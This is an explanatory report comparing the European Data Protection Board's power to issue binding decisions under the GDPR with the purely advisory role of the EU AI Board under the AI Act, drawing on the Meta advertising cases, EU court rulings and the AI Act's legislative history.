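# The European Data Protection Board as a model for the EU AI Board

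## What does the European Data Protection Board do, and when can it overrule a national authority?

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) is the European Union (EU) body in which national data protection authorities agree on how to apply the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The European Artificial Intelligence Board (AI Board) is a newer body of member-state representatives that advises on applying the EU's AI Act. The EU writes one law for all its members but leaves much of the enforcement to national authorities, which may interpret the law differently. Both boards address this problem. When data protection authorities disagree about a case, the EDPB can in some circumstances settle the dispute with a binding decision, which the AI Board cannot do.

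### The two laws

The GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, governs the processing of personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. An organisation that collects or uses such data needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6, which include the person's consent, the need to perform a contract with that person, and the organisation's "legitimate interests". Each member state has an independent data protection authority that handles complaints, investigates and can impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) does the same job for the EU's institutions.

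The AI Act, in force since August 2024, works more like a product safety law. It bans a few uses of AI and places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, as many medical devices do. It is also high-risk if it serves a purpose on the Act's list, which includes recruitment, credit scoring and border control, unless it poses no significant risk in practice. National market surveillance authorities enforce most of these rules. They check AI systems on the market and can restrict or withdraw them. A 2026 amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules and changed parts of their enforcement.

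The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind well-known chatbots. These models can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build them into their own products. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises them.

### Members and ordinary work

Article 68 of the GDPR gives the EDPB legal personality, so it can sue and be sued in its own name. Its members are the EDPS and the head of one data protection authority from each member state. Germany, which has a federal authority and regional ones, sends a joint representative. The GDPR also applies in the wider European Economic Area (EEA), so the authorities of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway take part, but without a vote. The members elect a chair and two deputy chairs from among themselves for five years, renewable once. The Commission may attend meetings but has no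 vote.

Article 69 forbids the EDPB to seek or take instructions from anyone. Its members are regulators who are also independent of their own governments, which may not tell them how to vote. The EDPS supplies the secretariat, but under Article 75 the secretariat's staff follow only the chair's instructions when they work for the EDPB.

The EDPB mostly produces advice. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), it adopted three new sets of guidelines in 2025, covering pseudonymisation, blockchain and how the GDPR fits with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It was also drafting guidelines with the Commission on how the GDPR fits with the AI Act.

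The EDPB also gives opinions under Article 64. A national authority must ask for one before it adopts certain measures, such as approving a multinational's rules for moving personal data between its own offices abroad. The EDPB issued 29 of these opinions in 2025 and 217 in total from 2018 through 2025.

An EDPB opinion is not binding, but if an authority declines to follow one, any other authority concerned or the Commission can refer the matter back to the EDPB for a binding decision.

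### How a cross-border case reaches the EDPB

The process that can lead to a binding decision starts with the one-stop-shop rule. Under this rule, a company that operates across borders deals mainly with one lead authority, in the country where it has its main EU base (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining one-stop-shop*). Articles 56, 60 and 65 of the GDPR set out the procedure, and the EDPB (2026) restated the main steps at the start of its latest binding decision.

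1. A person complains, usually to the authority at home, or an authority opens a case itself. If the processing crosses borders, the lead authority takes charge. Authorities in other countries where the company has offices, where the processing substantially affects people, or where someone has complained become "authorities concerned".
2. The lead authority investigates, shares what it finds and sends the others a draft decision.
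3. The others have four weeks to object. If none does, they count as having agreed, and the draft binds them.
4. If an authority objects, the lead authority can revise the draft, which gives the others two more weeks to respond. If it rejects the objection, it must refer the dispute to the EDPB.
5. The EDPB has one month to decide, by a two-thirds majority of its members. The chair can add a month for a complex case. If there is still no decision, the EDPB has two more weeks, and a simple majority is enough. The chair's vote breaks a tie.
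6. The lead authority issues the final decision on the basis of the EDPB's ruling, at the latest one month after the EDPB notifies it. If the outcome is to reject a complaint, the authority that received the complaint issues that decision instead.

An objection counts only if it is "relevant and reasoned", as defined in Article 4(24) of the GDPR. It must concern whether the company broke the GDPR or whether the lead authority's planned action complies with it, and it must clearly show that the draft decision poses significant risks to people's rights or, where relevant, to the free flow of data. The EDPB checks this first and takes no position on the substance of an objection that fails the test.

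The EDPB can overrule a national authority only on the points that another authority has raised. It cannot take up a case just because it disagrees with the result, and it never fines a company itself. Other authorities cannot object until the lead authority has produced a draft decision, so a slow lead authority can keep a dispute from reaching the EDPB for years. Article 65 also covers disputes over which authority should lead and cases where an authority ignores an EDPB opinion, but every dispute decision so far has come from an objection to a draft.

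Under Article 66, an authority that sees an urgent need to protect people can bypass the lead authority and impose measures on its own territory for up to three months. If it thinks lasting measures are necessary, it can ask the EDPB for an urgent opinion or an urgent binding decision. The EDPB then has two weeks to adopt it and needs only a simple majority.

### Twelve binding decisions

Between November 2020 and May 2026 the EDPB adopted ten binding decisions on disputes and two urgent ones. The table combines the cases in *Bindende besluiten*, the Dutch-language page of the EDPB's public register, with later cases from its annual report and its 2026 decision.

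| Date | Company and subject | Lead authority | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 2020 | Twitter: data breach | Ireland | Dispute |
| 12 July 2021 | Facebook: request from Hamburg for final measures | Ireland | Urgent |
| 28 July 2021 | WhatsApp: transparency | Ireland | Dispute |
| 15 June 2022 | Accor (hotels): marketing messages | France | Dispute |
| 28 July 2022 | Instagram: children's data | Ireland | Dispute |
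| 5 December 2022 | Facebook: behavioural advertising | Ireland | Dispute |
| 5 December 2022 | Instagram: behavioural advertising | Ireland | Dispute |
| 5 December 2022 | WhatsApp: service improvement | Ireland | Dispute |
| 13 April 2023 | Facebook: data transfers outside the EU | Ireland | Dispute |
| 2 August 2023 | TikTok: children's data | Ireland | Dispute |
| 27 October 2023 | Meta: behavioural advertising | Ireland | Urgent |
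| 28 May 2026 | VRT (Belgian broadcaster): cookie banner complaint | Belgium | Dispute |

Eight of the ten disputes began with an Irish draft decision, because many large technology companies have their EU headquarters in Dublin. The EDPB can also refuse an urgent request, as it did in 2021, when it told the Irish authority to investigate rather than take the final measures Hamburg wanted.

The EDPB's twelve binding decisions are few compared with the number of routine cases. In 2025 it counted 1,299 one-stop-shop procedures and 572 final decisions, and it adopted no binding decisions. It presented the absence of binding decisions as progress in building consensus among the authorities. That may be right, but the number would also be zero if authorities had grown more reluctant to object, or if lead authorities had circulated fewer contested drafts.

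### The Meta advertising case

The best-known use of the power concerns behavioural advertising, which means tracking what people do online to choose adverts for them. Shortly before the GDPR took effect, Facebook and Instagram required users to accept new terms of service to keep their access, according to KFM Radio's *A €210m fine has been imposed on Facebook*.

On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed complaints on behalf of individual users. Law Street Media reported that the Facebook and Instagram complaints came from people in Austria and Belgium. A parallel complaint from Germany concerned WhatsApp. The complainants argued that Meta, which owns all three services, was forcing people to consent.

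Facebook Ireland, which became Meta Platforms Ireland in 2022, answered that it was not relying on consent. It argued that a user who accepted the terms entered into a contract, that personalised adverts were part of the service under that contract, and that Article 6(1)(b) therefore allowed the processing. The distinction mattered because people can refuse or withdraw consent and keep using a service, but if the contract covers the advertising, a user who dislikes it can only leave.

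Ireland's Data Protection Commission led the case. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) judgment in *Data Protection Commission v European Data Protection Board* (2025), the Irish authority concluded in its drafts that the complainants had not shown that Meta was wrong to rely on contract. It did find fault with how Meta had informed its users and proposed fines of €36 million for Facebook and €23 million for Instagram, according to Irish Legal News' *Facebook and Instagram fined €390m over GDPR breaches*.

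Ten authorities objected, as Hill and Hunt (2023) noted. Their objections concerned the legal basis for targeted advertising and the scope of the investigation. The Irish authority had not established whether Meta was processing the especially sensitive data that Article 9 protects, such as data on health, beliefs or sexual orientation, and several authorities wanted it to find out. The authorities could not agree, so Ireland referred the cases to the EDPB.

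The EDPB decided all three on 5 December 2022. The question at the centre, in the words of the EDPB's *Binding Decision 3/2022 on the dispute submitted by the Irish SA*, was whether performing a contract is "a suitable legal basis for behavioural advertising". The EDPB held that it was not, since personalised advertising was not essential to the service that users had signed up for. It ordered the Irish authority to

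- remove its finding that Meta could rely on contract,
- find instead that Meta had infringed Article 6(1), and take corrective measures,
- open a new investigation into sensitive data, and send the other authorities a new draft decision on the results.

The Irish authority adopted its final decisions on Facebook and Instagram on 31 December 2022, four years and seven months after the complaints. In the Facebook decision, it recorded that the EDPB had directed it to change positions in its draft (Data Protection Commission, 2023). The fines were €210 million for Facebook and €180 million for Instagram, a total of €390 million, compared with the €59 million Ireland had proposed. Meta had three months to bring its processing into compliance.

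In the spring of 2023, Meta switched its legal basis from contract to "legitimate interests". Norway's authority thought this no better, imposed a temporary ban in Norway and asked the EDPB for an urgent decision. The Law Society of Ireland's *EDPB issues ‘urgent binding decision’ on Meta* (2023) reported that on 27 October 2023 the EDPB gave Ireland two weeks to ban the processing on either basis across the EEA. The EDPB therefore had to intervene a second time, ten months after the fines, before its view of the law led to an order to stop.

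### What the courts have ruled

The Irish authority carried out most of what the EDPB had ordered in December 2022, but it did not accept that the EDPB could order it to open a new investigation. In February 2023 it asked the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, to annul the parts of the EDPB's three decisions that required one.

The General Court dismissed the case on 29 January 2025. According to the CJEU's summary of the ruling, a binding decision must deal with everything raised in a relevant and reasoned objection. An authority can object that the draft decision leaves out part of the case, making it impossible to tell whether the company broke the law. If the EDPB agrees, it must be able to have the gap filled and, if the file contains too little information for that, to require further investigation. The judges added that a case can return to an earlier stage of the cooperation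 between authorities.

The court held that the EDPB may use this power only where it has identified a clear shortcoming in the lead authority's analysis that could have significant consequences. The authorities that make up the EDPB must make that judgement collectively, and the EU courts can review whether there was a proper objection and whether the instruction was lawful. The court also held that the lead authority keeps its independence and its freedom to prioritise its tasks, which only a national court can review. That seems to leave open how soon an authority must start an investigation the EDPB has ordered. The EDPB's annual report lists the three Irish actions as closed and mentions no appeal, so the ruling stands.

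The EDPB relied on this judgment in its decision of May 2026 on VRT, a Belgian public broadcaster. An individual represented by noyb had complained in Austria in 2021 about the cookie banner on VRT's website. The Belgian authority, which was the lead authority, proposed to dismiss the complaint as an abuse of the right to complain. It had reason to, since a Brussels court had quashed its decision in a very similar noyb case for not finding abuse. Only Austria objected, which was enough to start the procedure.

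VRT argued that the EDPB could not rule on the dispute because it was not about whether a company had broken the GDPR. The EDPB answered that it can also rule on the action an authority plans to take, including dismissing a complaint. It found no abuse and told the Belgian authority to examine the complaint on its merits and submit a new draft, as the EDPB (2026) announced in July.

The VRT case also shows how much time can pass outside the official limits. Austria objected on 22 September 2025, and the EDPB decided eight months later, on 28 May 2026. The EDPB still met its two-month deadline, because that period starts only when the chair and the lead authority agree that the file is complete, which they did on 31 March 2026.

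Companies have found it harder than authorities to challenge EDPB decisions in court. In 2021 the EDPB found that WhatsApp had broken GDPR provisions beyond those in the Irish draft decision, and it required Ireland to reconsider the fines, which came to €225 million. WhatsApp asked the General Court to annul the EDPB's decision. In December 2022 the court ruled the case inadmissible because it saw the EDPB's decision as an intermediate step, and it told WhatsApp to challenge the final Irish decision before an Irish court.

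The Court of Justice, the higher court, reversed this on 10 February 2026. In the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-97/23 P* (2026), the judges reasoned that the EDPB's decision was its final position on the dispute and bound every authority concerned. The decision was also of direct concern to WhatsApp, because the Irish authority had no discretion to change the result. WhatsApp can therefore challenge it directly in the EU courts. The case went back to the General Court, which must rule on the substance, including whether WhatsApp broke the GDPR.

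The ruling clears the way for other challenges to the EDPB's binding decisions. The EDPB listed seven more actions by Meta, WhatsApp and TikTok as still open, including Meta's challenges to the Facebook and Instagram advertising decisions. But in April 2025 the General Court dismissed as inadmissible Meta's request to annul an advisory EDPB opinion on "consent or pay", the model in which users either accept tracking or pay a fee. Meta has appealed.

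## Was the AI Board patterned on the European Data Protection Board, and why?

The AI Board was patterned only partly on the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). When the European Commission was planning the AI Act, it compared the future AI Board to the EDPB. Its proposal gave the AI Board members similar to the EDPB's, but took the Act's enforcement procedure from EU product safety law, in which the Commission settles disputes between countries. The member states later changed the AI Board's membership, making it less like the EDPB's than the Commission had proposed.

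### One sentence in a footnote

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, together with an impact assessment of the options it had considered. It planned to leave enforcement to national authorities, but it also wanted an EU-level mechanism for cross-border investigations and consistency, and a new EU body to give uniform guidance. The European Parliament had asked for such a body in October 2020.

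The Commission argued that without an EU board, member states could apply the rules very differently and would have no forum for reaching agreement. It expected this to weaken protection, create legal uncertainty and fragment the market. It also argued that the board had to be new, because no existing EU body could regulate AI across all sectors for both safety and fundamental rights. That would rule out giving the job to the EDPB, which has expertise in data protection but not, for example, in machinery safety.

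The Commission wrote in a footnote that the AI Board would be an independent EU body and that "its status would be similar to the European Data Protection Board".

The Commission did not explain what it meant by "status". The word most naturally refers to the board's legal form and independence, not its powers. The Commission described the board's job as giving guidance and did not mention binding decisions. Its summary of the options recorded only one rejected alternative to a board, which was having no EU cooperation at all, so the summary did not present a choice between an advisory board and one that can overrule national authorities.

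### What the Commission proposed

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* set out a membership for the AI Board similar to the EDPB's. Each member state would name a national supervisory authority for AI, and its head, or an official of similar rank, would sit on the board. The EDPS would also be a member.

The AI Board lacked the independence promised in the footnote. The Commission would chair it, call its meetings, prepare the agenda and provide its staff, and the board could adopt its own rules of procedure only with the Commission's consent. The Commission has none of these powers over the EDPB. The AI Board's role was to advise and assist the Commission, for example on technical standards and on guidelines for setting fines.

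Kilian Gross, a Commission official, presented this design to a Council working party in October 2021. His slides, *Proposal for AI Act* (Gross, 2021), gave national authorities the "key role for implementation" and described the EU level as "coordination of implementation and exchange". On that view, the board was a meeting place for regulators and had little need for powers of its own. But the Commission kept one important EU-level power for itself, that of deciding whether a national measure against an AI system was justified.

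### The product safety model

That arrangement comes from the rules the EU uses for goods such as toys, machinery and medical devices. A manufacturer must show that its product meets the legal requirements before selling it, often by following European technical standards. For some products, an outside body checks this. The manufacturer then adds the CE mark and can sell the product throughout the EU. National market surveillance authorities check products already on sale.

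The Commission applied this system to AI. Its proposal extended the EU's 2019 Market Surveillance Regulation to AI systems by providing that the word "product" in that law would include them. It also proposed a procedure for AI systems that present a risk:

1. If a national authority finds that such a system breaks the rules, it orders the company to fix, withdraw or recall it. If the problem extends beyond its own country, it informs the Commission and the other member states.
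2. If the company does not comply, the authority can restrict or ban the system on its national market. It must notify the Commission and the other member states.
3. They have three months to object. If nobody does, the measure counts as justified, and authorities in the other countries must also restrict the system.
4. If a member state objects, or the Commission thinks the measure breaks EU law, the Commission consults the country and the company. It must decide within nine months of the notification.
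5. If the Commission finds the measure justified, all member states must ensure that the system leaves their markets. If not, the country that imposed the measure must lift it.

Steps 4 and 5 are the Union safeguard procedure. The AI Board has no role in them, so the Commission does the job that the EDPB does when data protection authorities disagree. The procedure also has no lead authority, so any national authority can act on its own market without waiting for the country where the company is based.

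The Commission chose this design mainly for consistency with existing law. Many high-risk AI systems are parts of products that already go through safety checks, and the Commission wanted to avoid duplicate procedures and extra costs. The authority that already supervised a type of product would also supervise the AI in it. For the same reason, financial supervisors would oversee AI in banks. Member states could rely on existing authorities instead of creating new ones.

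This reasoning is less convincing for software that screens job applicants or scores people for credit, where the main risk is to fundamental rights. The Commission had considered separate rules for such systems, with documentation and information requirements for the companies that make them and more extensive risk management by the organisations that use them. It rejected the idea because users already had to comply with fundamental rights law, while the law had gaps for producers. It also thought that whoever designs and develops a system should be responsible for assessing it. This supports checking systems before sale, but it does not explain why the Commission should settle disputes about them afterwards.

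The two laws also have different legal bases. The GDPR is based on Article 16 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which protects personal data and requires independent authorities to oversee the rules. The Commission based the AI Act mainly on Article 114, which lets the EU harmonise internal market rules and does not require independent oversight. It used Article 16 only for specific rules on personal data, notably the limits on police use of real-time facial recognition and similar technology in public places. Relying mainly on Article 114 probably made it easier for the Commission to propose a board under its own control.

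### What the data protection authorities wanted

The day after publishing its proposal, the Commission asked the EDPB and the EDPS for their view. They replied on 18 June 2021 in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 5/2021*, which criticised both the board and the national authorities beneath it.

Their first objection was to the Commission's "predominant role". The Commission would be a member of the board, chair it and have a veto over its rules of procedure. They considered this incompatible with a body free from political influence. They wanted the board to have more autonomy, a clearer legal status and the right to act on its own initiative. They also wanted it to be able to propose changes to the list of high-risk uses, since the authorities applying the law would see where the list was out of date. They suggested that the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency could attend as an observer.

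The EDPB and EDPS also pointed out that the board had no enforcement powers, although many AI systems would be used in several countries. They proposed giving companies and the people affected a single point of contact for each AI system. If an organisation was active in more than half of the member states, the board could choose the national authority responsible for enforcing the Act for that system.

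This would have varied the one-stop-shop by letting the board choose a country other than the one where the company has its main EU base. But the EDPB and EDPS asked only for "sufficient and appropriate powers", not for a power to settle disputes like the EDPB's. The EDPB had itself adopted just one binding decision by then.

The EDPB and EDPS wanted national AI supervisors to be completely independent. They noted that the draft did not require this and even made supervisors report to the Commission on market surveillance. They also wanted data protection authorities to take on the role in every country. They argued that these authorities were already applying the GDPR to AI systems and had experience of assessing risks to fundamental rights. They also argued that this would give companies a single regulator when they processed personal data and reduce the risk of contradictory decisions.

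The EDPB's members were recommending themselves as AI supervisors. Their argument was strong for AI that processes personal data, which they expected to include most systems covered by the Act, but weaker for AI in industrial machinery, where the main concern may be physical injury. The Commission's proposal gave them a narrower possible role, in which member states could choose either the data protection authority or the body that supervised the agencies using the AI to oversee police, migration and border systems.

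### How the member states changed the board

The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, rewrote the provisions in 2022. In May, France, which was chairing the negotiations, circulated a draft with the stated aim of giving the board more autonomy and a stronger role (Council of the European Union, *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil*, 2022).

In the French draft, a member-state representative would chair the board, and the Commission would attend without a vote. The national representatives would adopt the board's rules of procedure by a two-thirds majority and would no longer need the Commission's consent. The board could also issue opinions on its own initiative. These changes met several of the EDPB and EDPS's requests.

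But France also removed the feature that most resembled the EDPB, the seats for heads of national supervisory authorities. Each member state would instead appoint one representative for three years, renewable once. The representative would need relevant "competences and powers" at home but would not have to run a regulator. The EDPS would become an observer. France also wanted to add eight independent experts, two each from small companies, large companies, universities and civil society.

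The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), the final text that national ambassadors agreed in November, no longer included the experts. A permanent subgroup for stakeholders replaced them. Two further subgroups would bring together market surveillance authorities and the authorities that approve outside assessors. The board could support cross-border investigations only if the market surveillance authorities concerned agreed.

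The Council also dropped the requirement for each country to name a single national supervisory authority, so governments could divide the work among several bodies according to their "organisational needs". That made an EDPB-style board harder to set up, since many countries might no longer have one head of AI supervision to send.

Ministers adopted the Council's text on 6 December 2022, according to a press release (*Council of EU*, 2022). The Council explained that a stronger board would be better able to support member states in applying and enforcing the law. In line with that purpose, the Council also limited the Commission's discretion to set technical specifications and chose a procedure for regulating general-purpose AI in which governments would "keep the final say". "Autonomy" here therefore meant autonomy from the Commission. The text required the board to be objective and impartial,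 but did not make its members independent of the governments that appointed them.

### Parliament's independent office and the final compromise

The European Parliament wanted a stronger EU body. On 14 June 2023 it adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Its summary of that position, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, describes an independent AI Office in Brussels that would monitor whether countries applied the law consistently and coordinate joint investigations. The office would answer to Parliament and the Council.

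The office would have its own legal personality, like the EDPB. Mondaq's *European Parliament Adopts Negotiating Mandate on European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) lists the members of its management board, which would include the member states, the Commission, the EDPS and the EU agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity. This would have given the data protection side a say in running the office, but not control. The office would "mediate" serious disagreements between national authorities, but Parliament's summary does not mention a power to impose a solution.

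The provisional agreement that Parliament and the Council reached in December 2023 kept the name "AI Office" but not the independent body. Article 55b of the agreement, reproduced in Algolia's *AI Act*, describes the office as one the Commission had set up by its own decision. The final Act, as set out in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter VII*, gives the office the task of developing the EU's expertise and capabilities in AI. That is a reason to have specialists at EU level, but an independent agency could have employed them too. The Act's articles do not explain why they had to work for the Commission.

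The board in the final Act is close to the Council's version. It has one representative per member state, the EDPS observes, and the AI Office attends without a vote. Its task under Springlex's *Article 66 Tasks of the Board* (2024) is to "advise and assist" the Commission and the member states. The requests that the EDPB and EDPS had made in 2021 had mixed success:

| Request | Result in the final Act |
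|---|---|
| Less Commission control over the board | Largely adopted, though the AI Office provides the secretariat |
| Power to act on its own initiative | Adopted for opinions and recommendations |
| Power to propose changes to the high-risk list | The board can advise on changes |
| Independent national authorities | Authorities must use their powers independently and impartially |
| One contact point for each AI system | Not adopted |
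| One responsible authority, chosen by the board, for organisations active in most member states | Not adopted |
| Data protection authorities as the national AI supervisors | Not adopted as a general rule |
| Fundamental Rights Agency as an observer | No permanent place, but the board can invite other bodies |

The EDPB and EDPS had the most success with proposals to reduce the Commission's control, which the member states also wanted. They had less success with proposals that would have limited governments' freedom to choose their regulators or let the board decide which country handled a case. This was probably because national governments wanted to keep control, but there was also a practical reason to let them choose the regulators. The Act covers products as different as medical devices and recruitment software, and the authorities with the relevant expertise vary from country to country.

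## How do the two boards' powers differ?

The EDPB can overrule a national authority, while the AI Board can only give advice. Under the AI Act, the European Commission settles disputes between authorities. The Commission also enforces part of the Act directly, and the Digital Omnibus on AI enlarged that part in July 2026.

The table compares the two boards. For the AI Board, it follows the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 65* and the rules of procedure that the Board endorsed in November 2026.

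| | EDPB | AI Board |
|---|---|---|
| Members | The head of one data protection authority per member state, and the EDPS | One representative per member state, for three years, renewable once; the EDPS observes |
| Independence | Members may not take instructions from anyone | The Board must work objectively and impartially, but members may take instructions from their governments |
| Chair | Members elect one of their number for five years, renewable once | Formerly the country holding the Council presidency; now a member-state representative elected for two years |
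| Secretariat | EDPS staff, who follow only the chair's instructions | The AI Office, which also prepares the agenda |
| Legal personality | Yes | No |
| Can act on its own initiative | Yes | Yes, through recommendations and opinions |
| Opinions | Not binding, but ignoring one can lead to a binding decision | Not binding |
| Binding decisions | Yes, in disputes and urgent cases | No |

The AI Board has less need of legal personality than the EDPB because it takes no decisions that a company could challenge. The EDPB must defend its decisions in court, as it did against the Irish authority and WhatsApp. In some ways the AI Board resembles the expert groups that the Commission consults when it prepares policy. The AI Board's first rules of procedure cite the standard rules for those groups, and the Commission publishes the Board's minutes in the same register as theirs.

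### From a rotating chair to an elected one

The Council presidency passes to a new country every six months, and under the first rules the AI Board's chair moved with it. The Board therefore had five chairs in its first ten meetings: Hungary, Poland, Denmark, Cyprus and Ireland.

On 18 November 2026 the AI Board endorsed new rules under which it will elect a chair for a two-year term. The rules will apply from its next meeting, expected in early March (European Commission, *AI Board holds its tenth meeting*, 2026). Some had planned for an earlier change. *EU AI regulators' body set for staged reform* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported from internal documents that the first election could take place as early as December 2025.

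A chair with two years in office has more time to finish projects and need not follow the priorities of a Council presidency. That brings the AI Board a little closer to the EDPB. But its chair will still represent a member state, and the AI Office will still provide the staff.

### What the AI Board does

*Article 66* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists 15 tasks for the AI Board, many of which resemble the EDPB's ordinary work. The AI Board shares expertise among member states, comments on the Commission's guidelines and tries to align how national authorities work. It can advise on changes to the Act's list of banned practices. It also gives opinions when the Act's scientific panel of independent experts alerts the Commission to a risky general-purpose model.

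National authorities work together through two standing subgroups of the AI Board. Market surveillance authorities coordinate their checks in one, as they do under other EU product laws, and the authorities that approve outside assessors meet in the other. The Board has also set up other subgroups, including ones on technical standards and the overlap with medical device law.

Some of the AI Board's work has no counterpart at the EDPB. Article 66 lets it advise on digital skills, the uptake of AI and Europe's competitiveness in AI. The European Commission says the Board also advises member states on innovation policy, which "helps ensure that the EU stays competitive in AI".

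The AI Board spends a good part of its meetings on these subjects. In March 2026 members discussed how to align national AI strategies and encourage companies to adopt AI, according to the European Commission's *Seventh AI Board meeting* (2026). In November they heard from the Commission's envoy for industrial AI. The GDPR, by contrast, does not give the EDPB the task of promoting the use of personal data.

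A body that promotes AI may be inclined to treat AI companies leniently. The AI Board does not decide cases, which reduces this risk, but some of its advice affects enforcement, and its members must have relevant powers in their own member states.

The Omnibus, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gave the AI Board more to advise on. The Board must now adopt recommendations on promoting AI literacy, and the Commission must consider the Board's opinion on guidance for monitoring high-risk systems after sale.

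The Omnibus also set out the Board's role in judging codes of practice, which companies can follow voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. In August 2025 and July 2026, the Board published its own assessments, alongside the Commission's, that two codes were adequate, one on general-purpose models and the other on labelling AI-generated content. Under the amended Act, the Commission makes the assessment, "taking utmost account of the opinion of the Board".

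The Commission must take the AI Board's opinion seriously but does not have to follow it. If a data protection authority rejects an EDPB opinion, the EDPB can issue a binding decision, but the AI Board has no equivalent power.

### One dispute under both laws

Suppose a company in country A launches a tool that ranks job applicants. Country B's market surveillance authority concludes that the tool disadvantages women, but country A's authority disagrees. The AI Act's rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment apply only from 2 December 2027, so such a dispute is still some time away.

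Under Articles 79 and 81 of the AI Act, it would go as follows.

1. B's authority evaluates the tool. Because the problem concerns fundamental rights, it must involve the national bodies that protect them, such as an equality body.
2. If it finds a breach, it orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall the tool. The European Commission's *Article 79* allows at most 15 working days for this. If the problem extends beyond B, the authority also informs the Commission and the other member states.
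3. If the company does not do enough, B's authority restricts or bans the tool in B and notifies the Commission and the other member states.
4. A's authority has three months from receiving the notification to object. If no authority objects, and the Commission does not either, the measure counts as justified.
5. If A objects, the Commission consults B's authority and the company. According to the European Commission's *Article 81*, it must decide within six months of the notification. (The Commission's 2021 proposal had allowed nine.)
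6. If the Commission sides with B, every member state must restrict the tool, including A. If it sides with A, B must lift its measure.

The periods for objecting and deciding overlap, so if A objects on the last day, the Commission has only about three months left to decide. If the tool used a practice the Act bans outright, A would have 30 days to object and the Commission 60 days to decide. Neither article suspends B's measure in the meantime.

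Suppose the company also decides how the tool uses applicants' personal data, which makes it responsible for that use under the GDPR. A's data protection authority would lead the case, and B's would normally have to wait for the lead authority's draft decision before objecting. If A's authority rejected the objection, the EDPB would vote within two and a half months of receiving a complete file. B's authority could act sooner only in an urgent case.

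The AI Act therefore puts B in a stronger position at the start. B can protect its own residents during the dispute, and A has to object.

Under the GDPR, however, the EDPB can also rule on how the lead authority should respond to a breach, and its decisions in the Meta advertising cases led to much higher fines. Under Article 81 of the AI Act, the Commission decides only whether B's measure is justified. It cannot use the procedure to set a fine, so A and B could still punish the same breach differently.

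The GDPR also lowers the majority that the EDPB needs if the board is deadlocked. Article 81 of the AI Act does not specify what happens if the Commission misses its deadline.

### What the Commission enforces itself

The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes the AI Act's enforcement as a hybrid of central and national supervision. The central part has no equivalent in the GDPR, since the EDPB does not investigate or fine companies.

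The Commission alone is responsible for general-purpose models. Their providers must, among other things, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they used for training. Providers of models that pose systemic risks, for example to public security, must also evaluate the models and assess the risks.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, the AI Office can evaluate models, request information and corrective measures, and impose sanctions. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain to the Commission about the model's provider (European Commission, *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026).

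The AI Office also supervises some AI systems, meaning the finished products that people use. The original Act gave it a role where the same company had developed both the system and the general-purpose model behind it, as OpenAI has with ChatGPT. The Omnibus made the AI Office the only supervisor of these systems. It also extended the Office's powers to systems built on a model from another company in the same group, and to AI systems that form part of the very large online platforms and search engines designated under the Digital Services Act.

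National authorities keep some systems built on a company's own model:

- AI in products that EU safety law covers, such as medical devices,
- AI used in critical infrastructure,
- AI used in the administration of justice,
- certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions.

They also still supervise most organisations that use the AI Office's systems, such as an employer that uses another company's tool.

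For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can enter and seal business premises, copy records and order a company to provide access to the AI. It can legally bind a company to its promises to comply, and it can impose fines. If a company refuses to cooperate, the Office can add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. Companies can challenge fines at the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase them.

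If the maker of the recruitment tool had also developed the general-purpose model behind it, neither A nor B could act against the maker directly. B's authority would have to send a reasoned request to the AI Office, which would have four months to either agree to act or explain why it won't.

While the Omnibus was still a proposal, *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) warned that a duty to cooperate might not be enough to let national authorities start a case if the AI Office did not want to. The four-month rule at least guarantees them an answer, but it does not let them overrule a refusal. Data protection authorities, by contrast, can challenge a lead authority's decision not to act, as Austria did in the VRT case.

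### Would binding decisions make enforcement more uniform?

Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, see the AI Board's lack of binding power as a possible weakness. They note that the EDPB's binding power became critical in dealing with the Irish authority, which in their view had interpreted the GDPR in a highly idiosyncratic way. If some countries did the same with the AI Act, the AI Board could not correct them.

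Novelli and colleagues are particularly worried about biometric surveillance. The Act bans police from using real-time facial recognition in public places but allows a few exceptions, such as preventing a terrorist attack, and a government could interpret these broadly. The researchers think European oversight may be necessary in countries where democracy is weakening, to stop the authorities from using AI against legitimate protest.

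One reply is that the Commission can do the job instead. This is convincing for many commercial disputes, because national authorities do not have to wait for a lead authority, as they did for Ireland's. The AI Office also supervises many of the systems that the largest technology companies build on their own models. A lenient regulator in one country would therefore find it harder to protect a company across the EU.

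The Union safeguard procedure works less well for police surveillance because it begins only when a national authority takes a measure against an AI system. If the authority decides that its country's police have done nothing wrong and takes no measure, other countries have nothing to object to and the Commission has nothing to review. Authorities elsewhere can restrict the same system only in their own markets.

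Under Article 258 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Commission could still take a member state to the Court of Justice for breaking EU law. This infringement procedure would suit a case where national legislation allowed surveillance that the Act bans. The Commission would have some evidence, since countries must send it their national rules on real-time biometric identification, and their authorities must report on its use every year.

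But infringement cases often take years, and the Commission can choose not to bring one. It may hesitate for political reasons, especially if it needs the member state's support on other matters. The procedure is better suited to changing a bad law than to stopping police from scanning faces at next week's demonstration.

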